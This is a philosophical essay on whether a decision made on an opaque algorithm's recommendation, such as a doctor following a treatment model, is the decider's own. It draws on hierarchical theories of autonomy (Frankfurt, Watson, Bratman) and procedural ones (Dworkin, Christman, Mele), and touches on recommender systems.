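# Whether a Decision Made on an Opaque Algorithm's Advice Is Still One's Own

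## The question and the distinctions it needs

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the choice to that person. Hospitals use it to warn clinicians of sepsis, and banks use it to assess loan applicants. Much of this software comes from machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its users often cannot find out why it gave the output it did. They still make the decision, or at least sign it, and philosophers have begun to ask whether such a decision is really theirs. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) notes that research on algorithms and autonomy has tended to look at the people whom decisions affect, such as job candidates and prisoners up for parole, and focuses instead on the people who decide.

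Suppose a doctor must decide whether to start a risky treatment. She enters the patient's data into a model, which returns one word, "treat". When the model returned that word for similar patients in the past, treatment was right 90% of the time. She starts the treatment. The doctor is the decider, and the patient is the person decided about.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and attaches a different responsibility to each. Here the prediction is an estimate that this patient will do better with the drug than without it, and the recommendation is to treat. The doctor makes the decision when she settles on treating, and a nurse executes it by starting the drip. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, stresses the difference between deciding and acting. A decision is a state of mind, a choice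 among possible actions that the person can still revise. If the pharmacy has run out of the drug, the doctor has still decided to treat, even though the patient has not been treated. She considers the algorithm's advice while deliberating, before anyone acts, so knowing who started the drip does not settle whose decision it was.

### What the doctor may know

The doctor might have only the output "treat" from a program she knows nothing about, which is a poor basis for a risky treatment.

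She might also have track-record evidence, which is evidence that a source is usually right. The 90% figure is evidence of this kind, and it is useful because the model may be right more often than she would be by herself. But she cannot tell from it whether today's patient is one of the 90 in 100 the model gets right or one of the 10 it gets wrong. More detailed figures help up to a point. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients had healthy kidneys and the model was right about 76 of them, but it was right about only 14 of the 20 with kidney disease. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but it is 95% for patients with healthy kidneys and 70% for those with kidney disease, so a doctor who knows her patient's kidneys are failing should hesitate. Even with these figures, she does not know why the model returned "treat".

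Buijsman and colleagues think that users of AI are often in roughly this position, with little beyond outputs and accuracy scores. They add that users also lack the warning signs that other machines provide. A radiologist who sees a patient moving during an MRI scan knows that the image will be poor. A neural network usually gives no comparable sign when a case falls outside what it can handle. Its confidence scores are a weak substitute, because tiny changes to an input can make it give a wildly wrong output with high confidence.

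A decision-maker may also have the operative grounds, which are the considerations that in fact produced the recommendation. For example, the output may have depended chiefly on a rising level of lactate in the blood, or on the code of the ward that sent the sample.

Evaluative access means both knowing the grounds for an output and being able to judge whether they are good. A doctor who learns that an output depended on a ward code will see that this is no reason to treat anybody. If it depended on a ratio of two proteins that no textbook connects with the disease, she may not be able to tell whether the reason is good. A post on a BMJ blog about systems that supply justifications for a black box's outputs faces this difficulty. Trained physicians should be able to tell a good medical justification from a bad one, but medical knowledge is incomplete in places. Conversely, a senior specialist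 may be well able to judge the grounds but have no way of learning them.

Systems can be equally accurate but differ in how well people can understand their reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI that mirrors human reasoning, includes a questionnaire in which respondents compare systems that are equally accurate in life-or-death decisions. One does not explain its process, another gives an explanation that is hard to understand, and another reasons much as a person would. The doctor's model could likewise be right in 90% of cases whether or not she has any access to the grounds for its advice, and raising its accuracy to 99% would not give her that access.

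### Grounds and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons a person acts on. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, and it does not justify the tax.

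With algorithmic advice, too, justifying reasons can differ completely from the operative grounds. Justifying reasons are considerations that would make a choice a good one, whether or not they produced it. Babushkina imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal without seeing it. A classifier with a high reported success rate gives a percentage for "dog". Unknown to its user, every wolf in the training pictures had snow behind it, and the classifier's output for wolves depends on the snow. If the animal is a dog photographed on a lawn, the output may well be correct, and the fact that the animal is a dog is an excellent justifying reason for adopting it. But the classifier gave that output because of the lawn, and it could give the same output for a wolf on the same lawn.

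So the recommendation "treat" can be right for the doctor's patient even if the patient's condition played no part in producing it. The operative grounds of the model's output are also easy to confuse with those of the doctor's own choice. If she follows the model because it is right nine times in ten, that success rate is her operative ground. She knows this ground but not what produced the recommendation. Much of the dispute about ownership is over whether knowing her own ground makes up for not knowing the model's.

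### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot learn or cannot understand the actual grounds for its output. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller 2025) begins with Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. Müller prefers a later version by Durán and Formanek, which concerns whether the person has access to the steps of the justification. Someone who asks a bank why it refused her a credit card wants to know what justified the refusal, not only what caused it. On either definition, a model may be opaque to a patient but clear to the doctor, or opaque to both but clear to its engineers.

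The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The company that sells the model could explain why it returned "treat" but declines to, because the method is a trade secret. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when an institution does not tell the people affected the grounds for a decision, even though it could find them out.

Even if the company publishes everything about the system, the doctor may still lack the expertise to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) draws on the researcher Jenna Burrell's point that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to a user without the necessary skills. A statistician could explain the system to the doctor.

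If the statistician has the whole model, and it is a large neural network, she can repeat the calculation and get "treat" again, but this does not tell her what about the patient mattered. The model may contain billions of numbers, and as Buijsman and colleagues observe, they typically do not correspond to quantities in the world, such as age or blood pressure. By contrast, if a paper scorecard gives two points for being over 65 and three for low blood pressure, and advises treatment at five, anyone who reads it can see the grounds for its advice.

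This is why full disclosure to an expert removes secrecy and lack of expertise but leaves the opacity that comes from a model's scale and form. A secretive company or a patient statistician has the grounds for the advice, or could work them out, even if the doctor cannot. With a large learned model, there may be nobody who can. Wood and Rebera add the practical problem that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone could finish reviewing it. They also allow that small learned models can be transparent, so learning from data does not by itself make a model opaque. It is less clear how permanent the opacity of large models is. Buijsman and colleagues write of what we do not know at present, whereas Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle.

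### Senses of "one's own"

People mean different things when they say that a decision is someone's own. In the weakest sense, a person owns a decision if the choice was up to her and she made it. Even this kind of ownership can be missing. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, doubts that the supervisor of a high-speed trading program has done anything at all when the program makes a trade.

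A decision can also be one's own in the sense of being authentic, or fitting one's values. Karlan, following David Brink, takes authenticity to require acting on ideals that one sincerely accepts, on reflection, at the time. It differs from autonomy, since a person can freely and rationally choose against her own values. Karlan's main medical example is Dahlia, a doctor who is deeply committed to respecting her patients' wishes and has an unconscious patient. A program that predicts patients' preferences favours aggressive treatment. Dahlia gives the treatment, but the patient wakes and would rather not have had it. Karlan counts the decision as inauthentic, even though Dahlia could not have known the patient's preference, because some lingering regret would be reasonable. This argument seems inconclusive, since people also regret bad luck in decisions that were entirely their own, and on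 a more subjective view Dahlia was true to her values throughout.

For Buijsman and colleagues, autonomy consists of authenticity and competence. A competent decider has the abilities the decision requires, including the ability to notice when she should doubt. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes people without this competence, who "rubber stamp" what the algorithm has prepared because they lack time, context or skills.

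Then there is answerability. Others can fittingly ask the decider for her reasons, and she can give them. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) ties it to reasons that others can inspect and to a real opportunity to alter or refuse the action, and points out that a record may identify who signed without explaining the grounds that person accepted. (Whether some harms leave nobody to answer for them, the so-called responsibility gap, is a separate dispute.)

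Some of these relations can hold without the others, even in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the doctor is at the end of a night shift with forty alerts to clear, and she clicks "accept" on every one. She made the decision to treat, and the patient's family may reasonably ask her why, but she used no skill in making it and has no reasons to give them. The decision may still fit her values, since she wants her patients to live. Or suppose the hospital's software orders the drug unless a doctor objects within ten minutes, and she is busy elsewhere. The drug is then ordered without her choosing it, although she would have chosen it.

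She might instead carefully read the validation study, look up the figures for kidney disease, examine the patient and accept the recommendation. But the developers trained the model to shorten hospital stays, a goal the study does not mention, and she cares about how her patients live after discharge. Her decision is competent by ordinary standards but at odds with her values.

Answerability is harder to judge. If the family asks why she treated this patient, she may recite the textbook indications, all of them true of the patient, even though she would have followed the model whatever it recommended. Those reasons justify the treatment, but they were not her operative grounds. Or she may give her actual grounds, that the model is right nine times in ten and nothing in her examination counted against its advice. The family may feel that this answer is about the model, when they asked about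 the patient.

Owning a decision also does not guarantee that the person it affects gets what she is due. Karlan imagines a hiring manager who does not care about fairness and is content with a biased shortlist. Her decision fits her values, but the applicants she never looked at still have good reason to complain.

### The strong thesis and its denial

The strong thesis is that ownership requires evaluative access. A decision that someone makes on an algorithm's recommendation is her own only if she can learn the operative grounds of the recommendation and judge whether they are good. The thesis states only a necessary condition, so a doctor with full access might still not own her decision, for example because she was threatened. The condition requires only the ability to evaluate the grounds, so a doctor who could have looked at them but did not bother still meets it. A defender of the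 thesis may find this too lenient.

Whether the thesis holds depends largely on what it means to own a decision. If it just means making the decision, the thesis is false, because the tired doctor made forty decisions in a row. The thesis is more plausible if ownership means competence or answerability. If it means authenticity, the defender has to say that a decision isn't one's own when the recommendation matches one's values only by luck.

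Karlan's hiring cases show why the thesis is attractive. Hallie wants to hire fairly. When a human assistant draws up her shortlist, she notices a pattern in the names and colleges, asks about it, hears that the assistant wants "the right kind of people", and refuses to use the list. When a program draws up the shortlist, she asks the company how it works and learns only that this is a business secret. The same bias could then affect her decision, against her own commitment, without her knowing. Babushkina comes close to the thesis by proposing a duty to evaluate an AI's output as a reason for action. She concludes that nobody should use such an output without some further check on its truth. That requires less than evaluative access, because someone who got a second opinion on the animal would have made the check and still know nothing about the snow.

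Those who deny the thesis hold that a decision can be the decider's own, in a sense worth caring about, even when she has no evaluative access. Wood and Rebera do not put it in these terms, but they argue that people of good character and practical judgement who have a minimum of knowledge about a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags someone as a threat. The operator reviews the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and stops there. The operator never learns what went wrong inside the system and doesn't need to. But the video gives the operator independent evidence, and a doctor may have nothing comparable.

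The amount of such evidence affects which cases the thesis covers. Deference, in the strict sense, is adopting another's conclusion because they reached it, without judging the case oneself. *Recommended Selves* (2026) reports that Doyle, a critic of relying on algorithms in this way, restricts his argument to "cases of pure deference" and leaves aside people who weigh the output together with their other evidence. The same paper points to decision theorists who think it rational to use actuarial reasoning in important life decisions. If they are right, following the 90% may be sensible, but a further argument is needed to show that doing so makes the decision the doctor's own.

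*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also raises a worry, taken from Zerilli and colleagues, that we may be applying a double standard by demanding more explanation from machines than people can always give. A doctor who acts on an older colleague's hunch has no evaluative access to its grounds, and she may not have much more when the hunch is her own. A defender of the strong thesis must either accept that those decisions are not hers or say what a colleague offers that a model with the same record does not. One difference, Karlan suggests, is that we can question our friends about their advice and hold them to account when it goes wrong.

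## Hierarchical theories and the endorsement of a recommendation

A doctor who follows an opaque model's advice might defend the decision as her own by saying that she has thought about relying on the model and is glad to do so. This is a strong defence on hierarchical theories of autonomy, which hold that a choice is one's own if one endorses, at a higher level, the motive behind it. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975), and both papers appear in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982).

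### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. A person can have many of these at once, and Frankfurt uses "will" for the one that moves her to act. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. In one of his examples, a physician who treats drug addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, but he doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her, and he thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

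He then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to move him, but the first always does. Because he sides with the desire to refrain, he can say that the force moving him is not his own, although the craving is literally his. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. Scanlon treats it as a coincidence that this addict wants to act on the desire that moves him. Yet Frankfurt concludes in his 1971 paper that the willing addict takes the drug "freely and of his own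 free will", and that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

Three doctors might be so used to following a model that none of them could bring herself to overrule it. One wishes she still trusted her own judgement, and another never thinks about her reliance on the model. The third believes the model is better than she is and would go back to following it if the habit weakened. All three know equally little about why the model returned "treat", but on Frankfurt's account the third doctor's decisions are her own in a way that the first doctor's are not.

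### Why should a higher desire speak for the agent?

Watson asks what gives a second-order desire its authority. A person could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. Watson says that adding second-order desires to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose the doctor wants her wish to follow the model to prevail, because following it is safer, but also wants to be someone who acts on what she sees at the bedside. A third-order desire might settle the matter, but then one can ask why that desire should have authority, and so on without end.

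Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. When a person identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson thinks Frankfurt is either arbitrarily refusing to continue the regress or admitting that commitment is what matters. In the second case, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action, without desires about her desires.

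Frankfurt revised his answer several times. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction among his notions. Frankfurt's later *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005) describes a person as wholehearted when she wants to be moved by the desire that does move her and no higher-order desire conflicts with it. This stops the regress, because an absence of conflict doesn't need another desire to approve it. But wholeheartedness in this sense is easy to achieve. Frankfurt says that people may accept their motives in "weary resignation", and that identifying with the contents of one's mind is largely the default condition. A doctor who has grown tired of objecting to the model might qualify. Peeters finds satisfaction too weak a criterion for being a person, and Taylor, in *Identification and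 Quasi-Desires*, objects that Frankfurt's analysis rests on the person's own attitudes towards her desires.

Watson's own proposal distinguishes valuing something from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing it. A person's values are, roughly, the ends and principles she would defend, when calm and honest, as making for a good life. Her values, factual beliefs and probability estimates together yield a judgement about what to do, all things considered. She acts freely when the considerations behind that judgement are also the ones that move her to act. Her values need no higher-level approval, because she can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left.

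Michael Bratman explains a person's standpoint through her plans and policies. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the fact that adults form plans and policies that organise their activity over time. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) includes in a person's standpoint her general policies, among them policies about how much weight to give a consideration when she deliberates. Her plans for today refer to earlier and later plans, and these connections resemble the psychological continuity that, on theories descended from Locke, makes someone the same person over time. A passing desire does not create such connections. Intentions also have to meet stricter standards than desires. As Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains, a person can desire two incompatible things but cannot intend to obtain both.

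### Why the verdict is permissive

Suppose the doctor adopts a policy of following the model unless she has definite evidence against its advice. She has read its record, thinks she would do worse alone, and has no wish to work differently. On Frankfurt's account, she acts on a desire to follow the model, wants to act on that desire, and feels no inner resistance to it. On Watson's, she values her patients' recovery, uses the model's 90% success rate in estimating probabilities, judges that following it is best, and does so. Her policy also gives the model's output a settled weight in her deliberation and organises her work from year to year, as Bratman's account requires.

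None of these accounts explicitly addresses what produced the word "treat", because they all concern how a person's motives relate to the rest of her mind. Frankfurt is the most open about how little else matters to him. He calls the unity of a free will "purely structural" and says it could result from causes outside the person's control or even from blind chance. Aristotle held that we are responsible for our characters because we helped to produce them, but Frankfurt thinks a person takes responsibility for a disposition by identifying with it, whether or not she caused it. His 1971 paper even allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, so a doctor who endorsed the model because she liked its logo could pass his test. Watson's test is somewhat harder to pass, because a doctor who values her patients' recovery and knows nothing of the model's record will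 not ordinarily judge that following it is best.

This permissiveness makes sense because people seldom know what caused their desires. If ownership required them to know, hardly any choice would be anyone's own. Frankfurt says at the start of his 2004 lectures that we are not satisfied to think that "transient and opaque impulses" drive our actions, but he presents this as part of taking ourselves seriously. He does not make knowing a motive's causes a condition of its being ours.

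Watson's account does impose one limit, because it separates a person's values from her estimates of probability. The doctor can borrow a probability from the model and still apply her own values to it, but a recommendation may come with somebody else's values already built in. Let *p* be the chance that the drug works, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the harm if it doesn't. Treating is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the developers counted the benefit as four times the harm, their model recommends treatment whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If the doctor thinks the side effects are as bad as the cure is good, her own threshold is 50%. For a patient with a 30% chance, the model returns "treat", although by her own values she should not treat. If it had returned "30%", she could have worked this out. The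 90% success rate doesn't help her, since whoever judged whether the earlier treatments were right also had to weigh benefits against harms.

### Endorsement under a description

A person can endorse a policy under one description and reject it under another. The doctor endorses her policy as "following good medical evidence". Suppose that in the hospital's records, patients who had missed appointments did worse on the drug because staff followed them up less carefully, so the model recommends the drug more readily for patients who kept their appointments. The doctor thinks it is wrong to ration treatment this way, so she would reject the same policy if someone described it as "following a model that favours people who keep appointments".

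Frankfurt came close to this problem in a footnote to the 1971 paper. He imagines someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves her, without knowing what that is. Frankfurt notes that the admirer need not already have the desire in question, but he calls such cases non-standard and does not discuss them further. The doctor's attitude to the model is much like the admirer's. If the admired person acts from spite, the admirer has endorsed spite under the description "whatever moves her", and might be horrified to learn that spite is what moves her.

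A defender of Frankfurt can answer that the model's grounds are not the doctor's motives. She knows that she wants to help her patient and that she relies on the model because she believes it is usually right, and she endorses both. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, her decision would have been mistaken but still hers. This seems right about errors of fact, but the appointments are a harder case. The laboratory's mistake gives her a false belief, but she still acts on the kind of consideration she accepts. With the model, a consideration she would refuse to count has helped to determine, through her choice, who gets the drug.

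One could amend the test so that her endorsement counts only if she would still give it after learning what the output depended on. Frankfurt leaves room for something similar. He says that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. In a footnote he also mentions, without discussing, the idea that what is important to us depends partly on what we would care about if we were properly acquainted with it.

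The amended test gives a plausible result about the appointments, since the doctor would withdraw her endorsement if she knew the output depended on them. But it doesn't establish the strong thesis that ownership requires evaluative access. If the output depended on lactate and blood pressure instead, her endorsement would survive, and the decision would be hers even though she never learned the grounds. She cannot tell which kind of model she has, and Karlan's hiring manager is in the same position with her secret shortlist. On this view, evaluative access is a way of finding out whether a decision is one's own, not part of what makes it so. A defender of the strong thesis may reply that ownership one cannot check is of little use to someone trying to act on her values.

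### From the policy to the patient

Even if the doctor owns her policy, she may not own every decision made under it. On Bratman's view, governing oneself over time requires governing oneself at each relevant moment. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens. He manages himself successfully, but he doesn't govern himself while they sing. A doctor might arrange for the software to order the drug automatically whenever it recommends treatment. She owns that arrangement, but on Bratman's account it does not make her self-governing when each order goes through.

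If she considers each recommendation and could refuse it, her endorsement of the policy can carry over to each decision, but only when she acts because of that policy. If she accepts forty alerts in a row at the end of a night shift because she wants to finish, she isn't acting on the policy, even though she would still endorse it if asked. By Frankfurt's test, she is then like the unwilling addict if she disapproves of this motive, and like the wanton if she doesn't care what moves her.

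The case is harder when she applies the policy conscientiously but feels that the drug is wrong for this patient. Suppose the model was right in 70% of past disagreements of this sort. She might judge, all things considered, that she should follow it again. The decision is then her own by Watson's test, despite her unease, because her values and her beliefs about the model's record support it. The result is less clear by Frankfurt's test, since she may still be wholehearted if the unease is only a contrary impulse that she is content to overrule, but not if part of her wants to be the kind of doctor who would act on it.

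The doctor may also have a definite reason to depart from the model. In Bratman's example, a law student switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps the larger plan of earning a degree. If the student has conclusive reason to switch, refusing would be stubborn. Similarly, a doctor who rejects the model's advice because of a known allergy keeps to her larger policy of acting on the best evidence. However, if the developers replace the model through retraining but keep its name, she may continue a policy of relying on it even though it is no longer the model she endorsed.

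### Systems that learn from behaviour

An observer who sees only the doctor's clicks cannot tell whether the doctor accepted a recommendation after careful thought or out of exhaustion. Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* makes a similar point about social media, where algorithms choose what users see mainly by predicting what they will engage with. Brown uses Frankfurt's theory to explain what is wrong with choosing content this way. When a video plays for twelve seconds, the user may like such videos, or she may think them a waste of time and wish they didn't catch her eye. She may have hated this one, or not been watching because her spouse was talking to her. The system records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to offer her similar videos.

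Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts, in which P is a probability:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

A 10% chance that the user will share a post adds as much to its score as certainty that she will like it. The negative terms lower the rank of some poor material, but no term represents what she wants to want. Brown therefore argues that these systems frustrate second-order desires by design.

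Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence that people use digital media more than they would choose to. In the experiment, smartphone users could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence of a conflict between what people do and what they would choose in advance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recommendation algorithms from everything else that makes a phone hard to put down.

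Opacity is not the main problem here. If a platform published the formula and every number in it, the feed could still pull users towards videos they would rather not want. A system that asked people what they wished to see might serve their second-order desires well, even if nobody could follow its calculations. Similarly, a hospital model trained on which alerts doctors accepted would learn from the choices they made on their worst nights as well as their best, even if the doctors knew this.

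Opacity matters more to the other part of Brown's account of authenticity, self-understanding. Recommendations can help people understand themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. But users have to guess why they see what they see. Brown imagines Farah, who regards herself as a progressive Muslim and notices that her feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and begins to see less of her relatives. But the system may have chosen the material because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Farah endorses her motive, but she is trying to overcome a trait she may not have. A doctor could make the same mistake. If a model keeps recommending treatment for patients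 she would have left alone, she may decide that she is too cautious and change how she practises, when the model's recommendations differed from hers because of the patients' record of keeping appointments.

After some years she may also come to share the priorities built into the model, and then she will endorse its advice wholeheartedly because it has shaped the values by which she judges it. Watson admits in his 1982 introduction that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and that brainwashing is as much a problem for his own theory as for Frankfurt's. Frankfurt accepts this consequence, and says that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, they may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, much as two people who flick two switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. John Christman instead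 makes ownership depend partly on how the person acquired the desire.

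## Procedural theories and the history of a decision

Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to sell her house and also makes her glad that she wants to. She wants to sell, wants that desire to move her, and feels no conflict about it. By Frankfurt's test she sells of her own free will, although the sale is plainly the hypnotist's doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* counts such cases as an important difficulty for theories on which autonomy depends only on the present structure of a person's attitudes. Endorsements have causes, just as desires do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), oppression can taint a person's judgements about herself as much as her everyday decisions.

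Philosophers agree that brainwashing destroys autonomy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes that they disagree about why. Procedural theorists think brainwashing destroys autonomy because of how the person acquired her attitudes.

### Dworkin's procedural independence

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must meet procedural constraints. He called this requirement procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, the requirement rules out psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning.

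Substantive independence, unlike procedural independence, means not living under other people's direction. Someone who joins a monastery gives up much of her substantive independence, but on Dworkin's view she can do so autonomously. By the same reasoning, a doctor can autonomously adopt a policy of following a model. She lacks procedural independence if the hospital threatened to fire her unless she followed the model, or if the company that sells the model made up its 90% success rate. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a similar case in which an employer gets an employee to work unpaid by lying that the company will otherwise fail. The employee does want to save the company, but the choice isn't autonomous.

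Nothing on Dworkin's list obviously covers a model that nobody understands. The model may favour patients who keep their appointments without the doctor or the developers knowing it, in which case nobody has deceived or manipulated the doctor. Stretching "unacceptable social conditioning" to fit this case would require saying what makes conditioning unacceptable, since a medical education conditions people too. John Christman's answer is, roughly, to let the person judge the process that shaped her.

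### Christman's two tests

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the first version of Christman's theory, published in 1991. It sets three conditions for a person to be autonomous relative to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. The woman selling her house would presumably have resisted if she had seen what the hypnotist was doing, so her desire fails the first condition. If he had also taken away her ability to object, her failure to resist would not count in the desire's favour.

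Mele noticed that Christman's rationality condition applied only to reflection on how the desire developed, so a person could meet it and still be irrational now. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman mentions another difficulty, that people can judge a trait and its origins differently. He might, for example, love being able to play the piano but hate the methods his "crotchety old teacher" used. A pupil who would have resisted those lessons fails the 1991 test, though her playing seems fully her own.

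Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* contains a revised version of his account, which Quante quotes in full in *Autonomous by default* (2012). It concerns a person's basic values and commitments. She must be competent to form effective intentions on the basis of a commitment, and must have a general capacity to reflect on it critically. The historical condition is hypothetical. She would not be alienated from the commitment if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of how it arose, with nothing distorting her reflection. To be alienated is to feel and judge that the commitment has no place in an acceptable story of one's life.

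The pianist passes this version because she would not disown her playing even after recalling the lessons. The change also matters for algorithms. Suppose the developers trained the doctor's model on patient records without seeking the patients' permission. The doctor would have objected at the time, but even knowing this, she might still think she ought to rely on the model.

It is less clear how much alienation it takes to fail the test. Quante finds that Christman wavers between ordinary rejection of a trait and "deep alienation", which damages a person's ability to function. If only deep alienation counts, the test is very easy to pass. A doctor who learned about the appointments would be angry and stop using the model, but she would still be able to function. The test therefore bears on algorithmic advice only if ordinary rejection is enough to fail it.

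### Mele's manipulated agents

Alfred Mele's best-known case, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive. Without telling either of them, he has psychologists find out what drives Ann and has brainwashers give Beth the same values, erasing any that compete. Beth now resembles Ann in every relevant respect, and she endorses her new life as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in living this way and Beth isn't.

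Beth's case is a problem for Christman as well as for Frankfurt. If she learned what the dean had done, she might be grateful to him, because she would judge it by the values he gave her. Christman can reply that the brainwashing distorts her reflection. But the brainwashers left her powers of reasoning intact, and it is hard to call her new values a distortion without assuming they are not really hers. Mele relies on what actually happened to Beth instead of how she would react to it. The brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she cannot shed.

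A doctor who has come to share a model's priorities after years of using it may be in a position like Beth's, or may have learned from experience. On Mele's view, it depends on how she changed. If she followed up her patients, saw that they did better when the model's advice was cautious, and revised her opinion, she used her own capacities. If the software always displayed treatment as the default and her sense of a normal case shifted as a result, it may have bypassed those capacities. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes the many outside influences that change people's views while preserving their autonomy from "digital rhetoric", which tends to undermine people's ownership of their views.

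A person's satisfaction with relying on an algorithm is poor evidence of whether her decisions are her own. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which is about AI systems that behave like people, observes that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement "may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement". Wenzel makes a related argument in a master's thesis on TikTok, *Choosing 'For You'* (2025). As the recommendation algorithm adjusts, it might change a user's capacity to reflect critically on how much she watches. She would then be judging the app's influence with a capacity that the app had altered.

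Mele later devised a case that is awkward for historical theories in general. A being called Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a self-controlled man who, thirty years later, will deliberate rationally and do what she wants. She bypasses none of his capacities, because he had none when she acted. A historical theorist must either accept that the man's decision is his own or explain why Diana's plan matters when unplanned natural causes could have produced the same man. Explaining why a plan matters does not help much with the appointments model, since nobody planned for it to favour reliable attenders.

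### Content-neutrality and its critics

Dworkin's and Christman's theories are content-neutral, meaning that they place no restriction on what a person can autonomously want, value or choose. Their conditions concern only how she came to have an attitude or how she holds it. Even a preference for obeying somebody else can in principle meet them, and being good is not enough for a preference to do so. Such theories can still be demanding, since many people's preferences would not survive rational reflection free of self-deception.

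Critics think some preferences are incompatible with autonomy no matter how a person acquired them. Their standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, asks how a concept of choice can "explain the choice not to choose". On strong substantive theories, a preference for subservience cannot be autonomous. Weak substantive theories do not directly exclude any preference, but they require the person to have attitudes such as self-respect.

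Paul Benson's objection, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, targets Christman in particular. In his example, a successful and popular college student feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and make-up. She absorbed the fashion industry's norms so thoroughly that she would not have resisted the process even if she had been aware of it. In Susan Wolf's more extreme example, JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up to share his father's values and endorses them completely. Wolf denies that he is free, because his upbringing has ruined his ability to tell right from wrong.

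Defenders of content-neutrality reply that governing oneself is different from governing oneself well. Denying that people with unacceptable values are autonomous gives others an excuse to overrule them for their own good. Uma Narayan describes women in a Sufi community in India who live in relative seclusion. The women say openly that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them. It would be presumptuous to tell them that the choice is not theirs. On Marilyn Friedman's compromise view, choosing a subservient role can be autonomous, but less so than rejecting the norms behind it.

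This reply is persuasive against a ban on particular preferences but weaker against Benson, who questions the student's ability to assess the norms she has absorbed. A content-neutral theorist could say that some upbringings distort reflection, but would then have to identify those upbringings without assuming that the resulting norms are bad.

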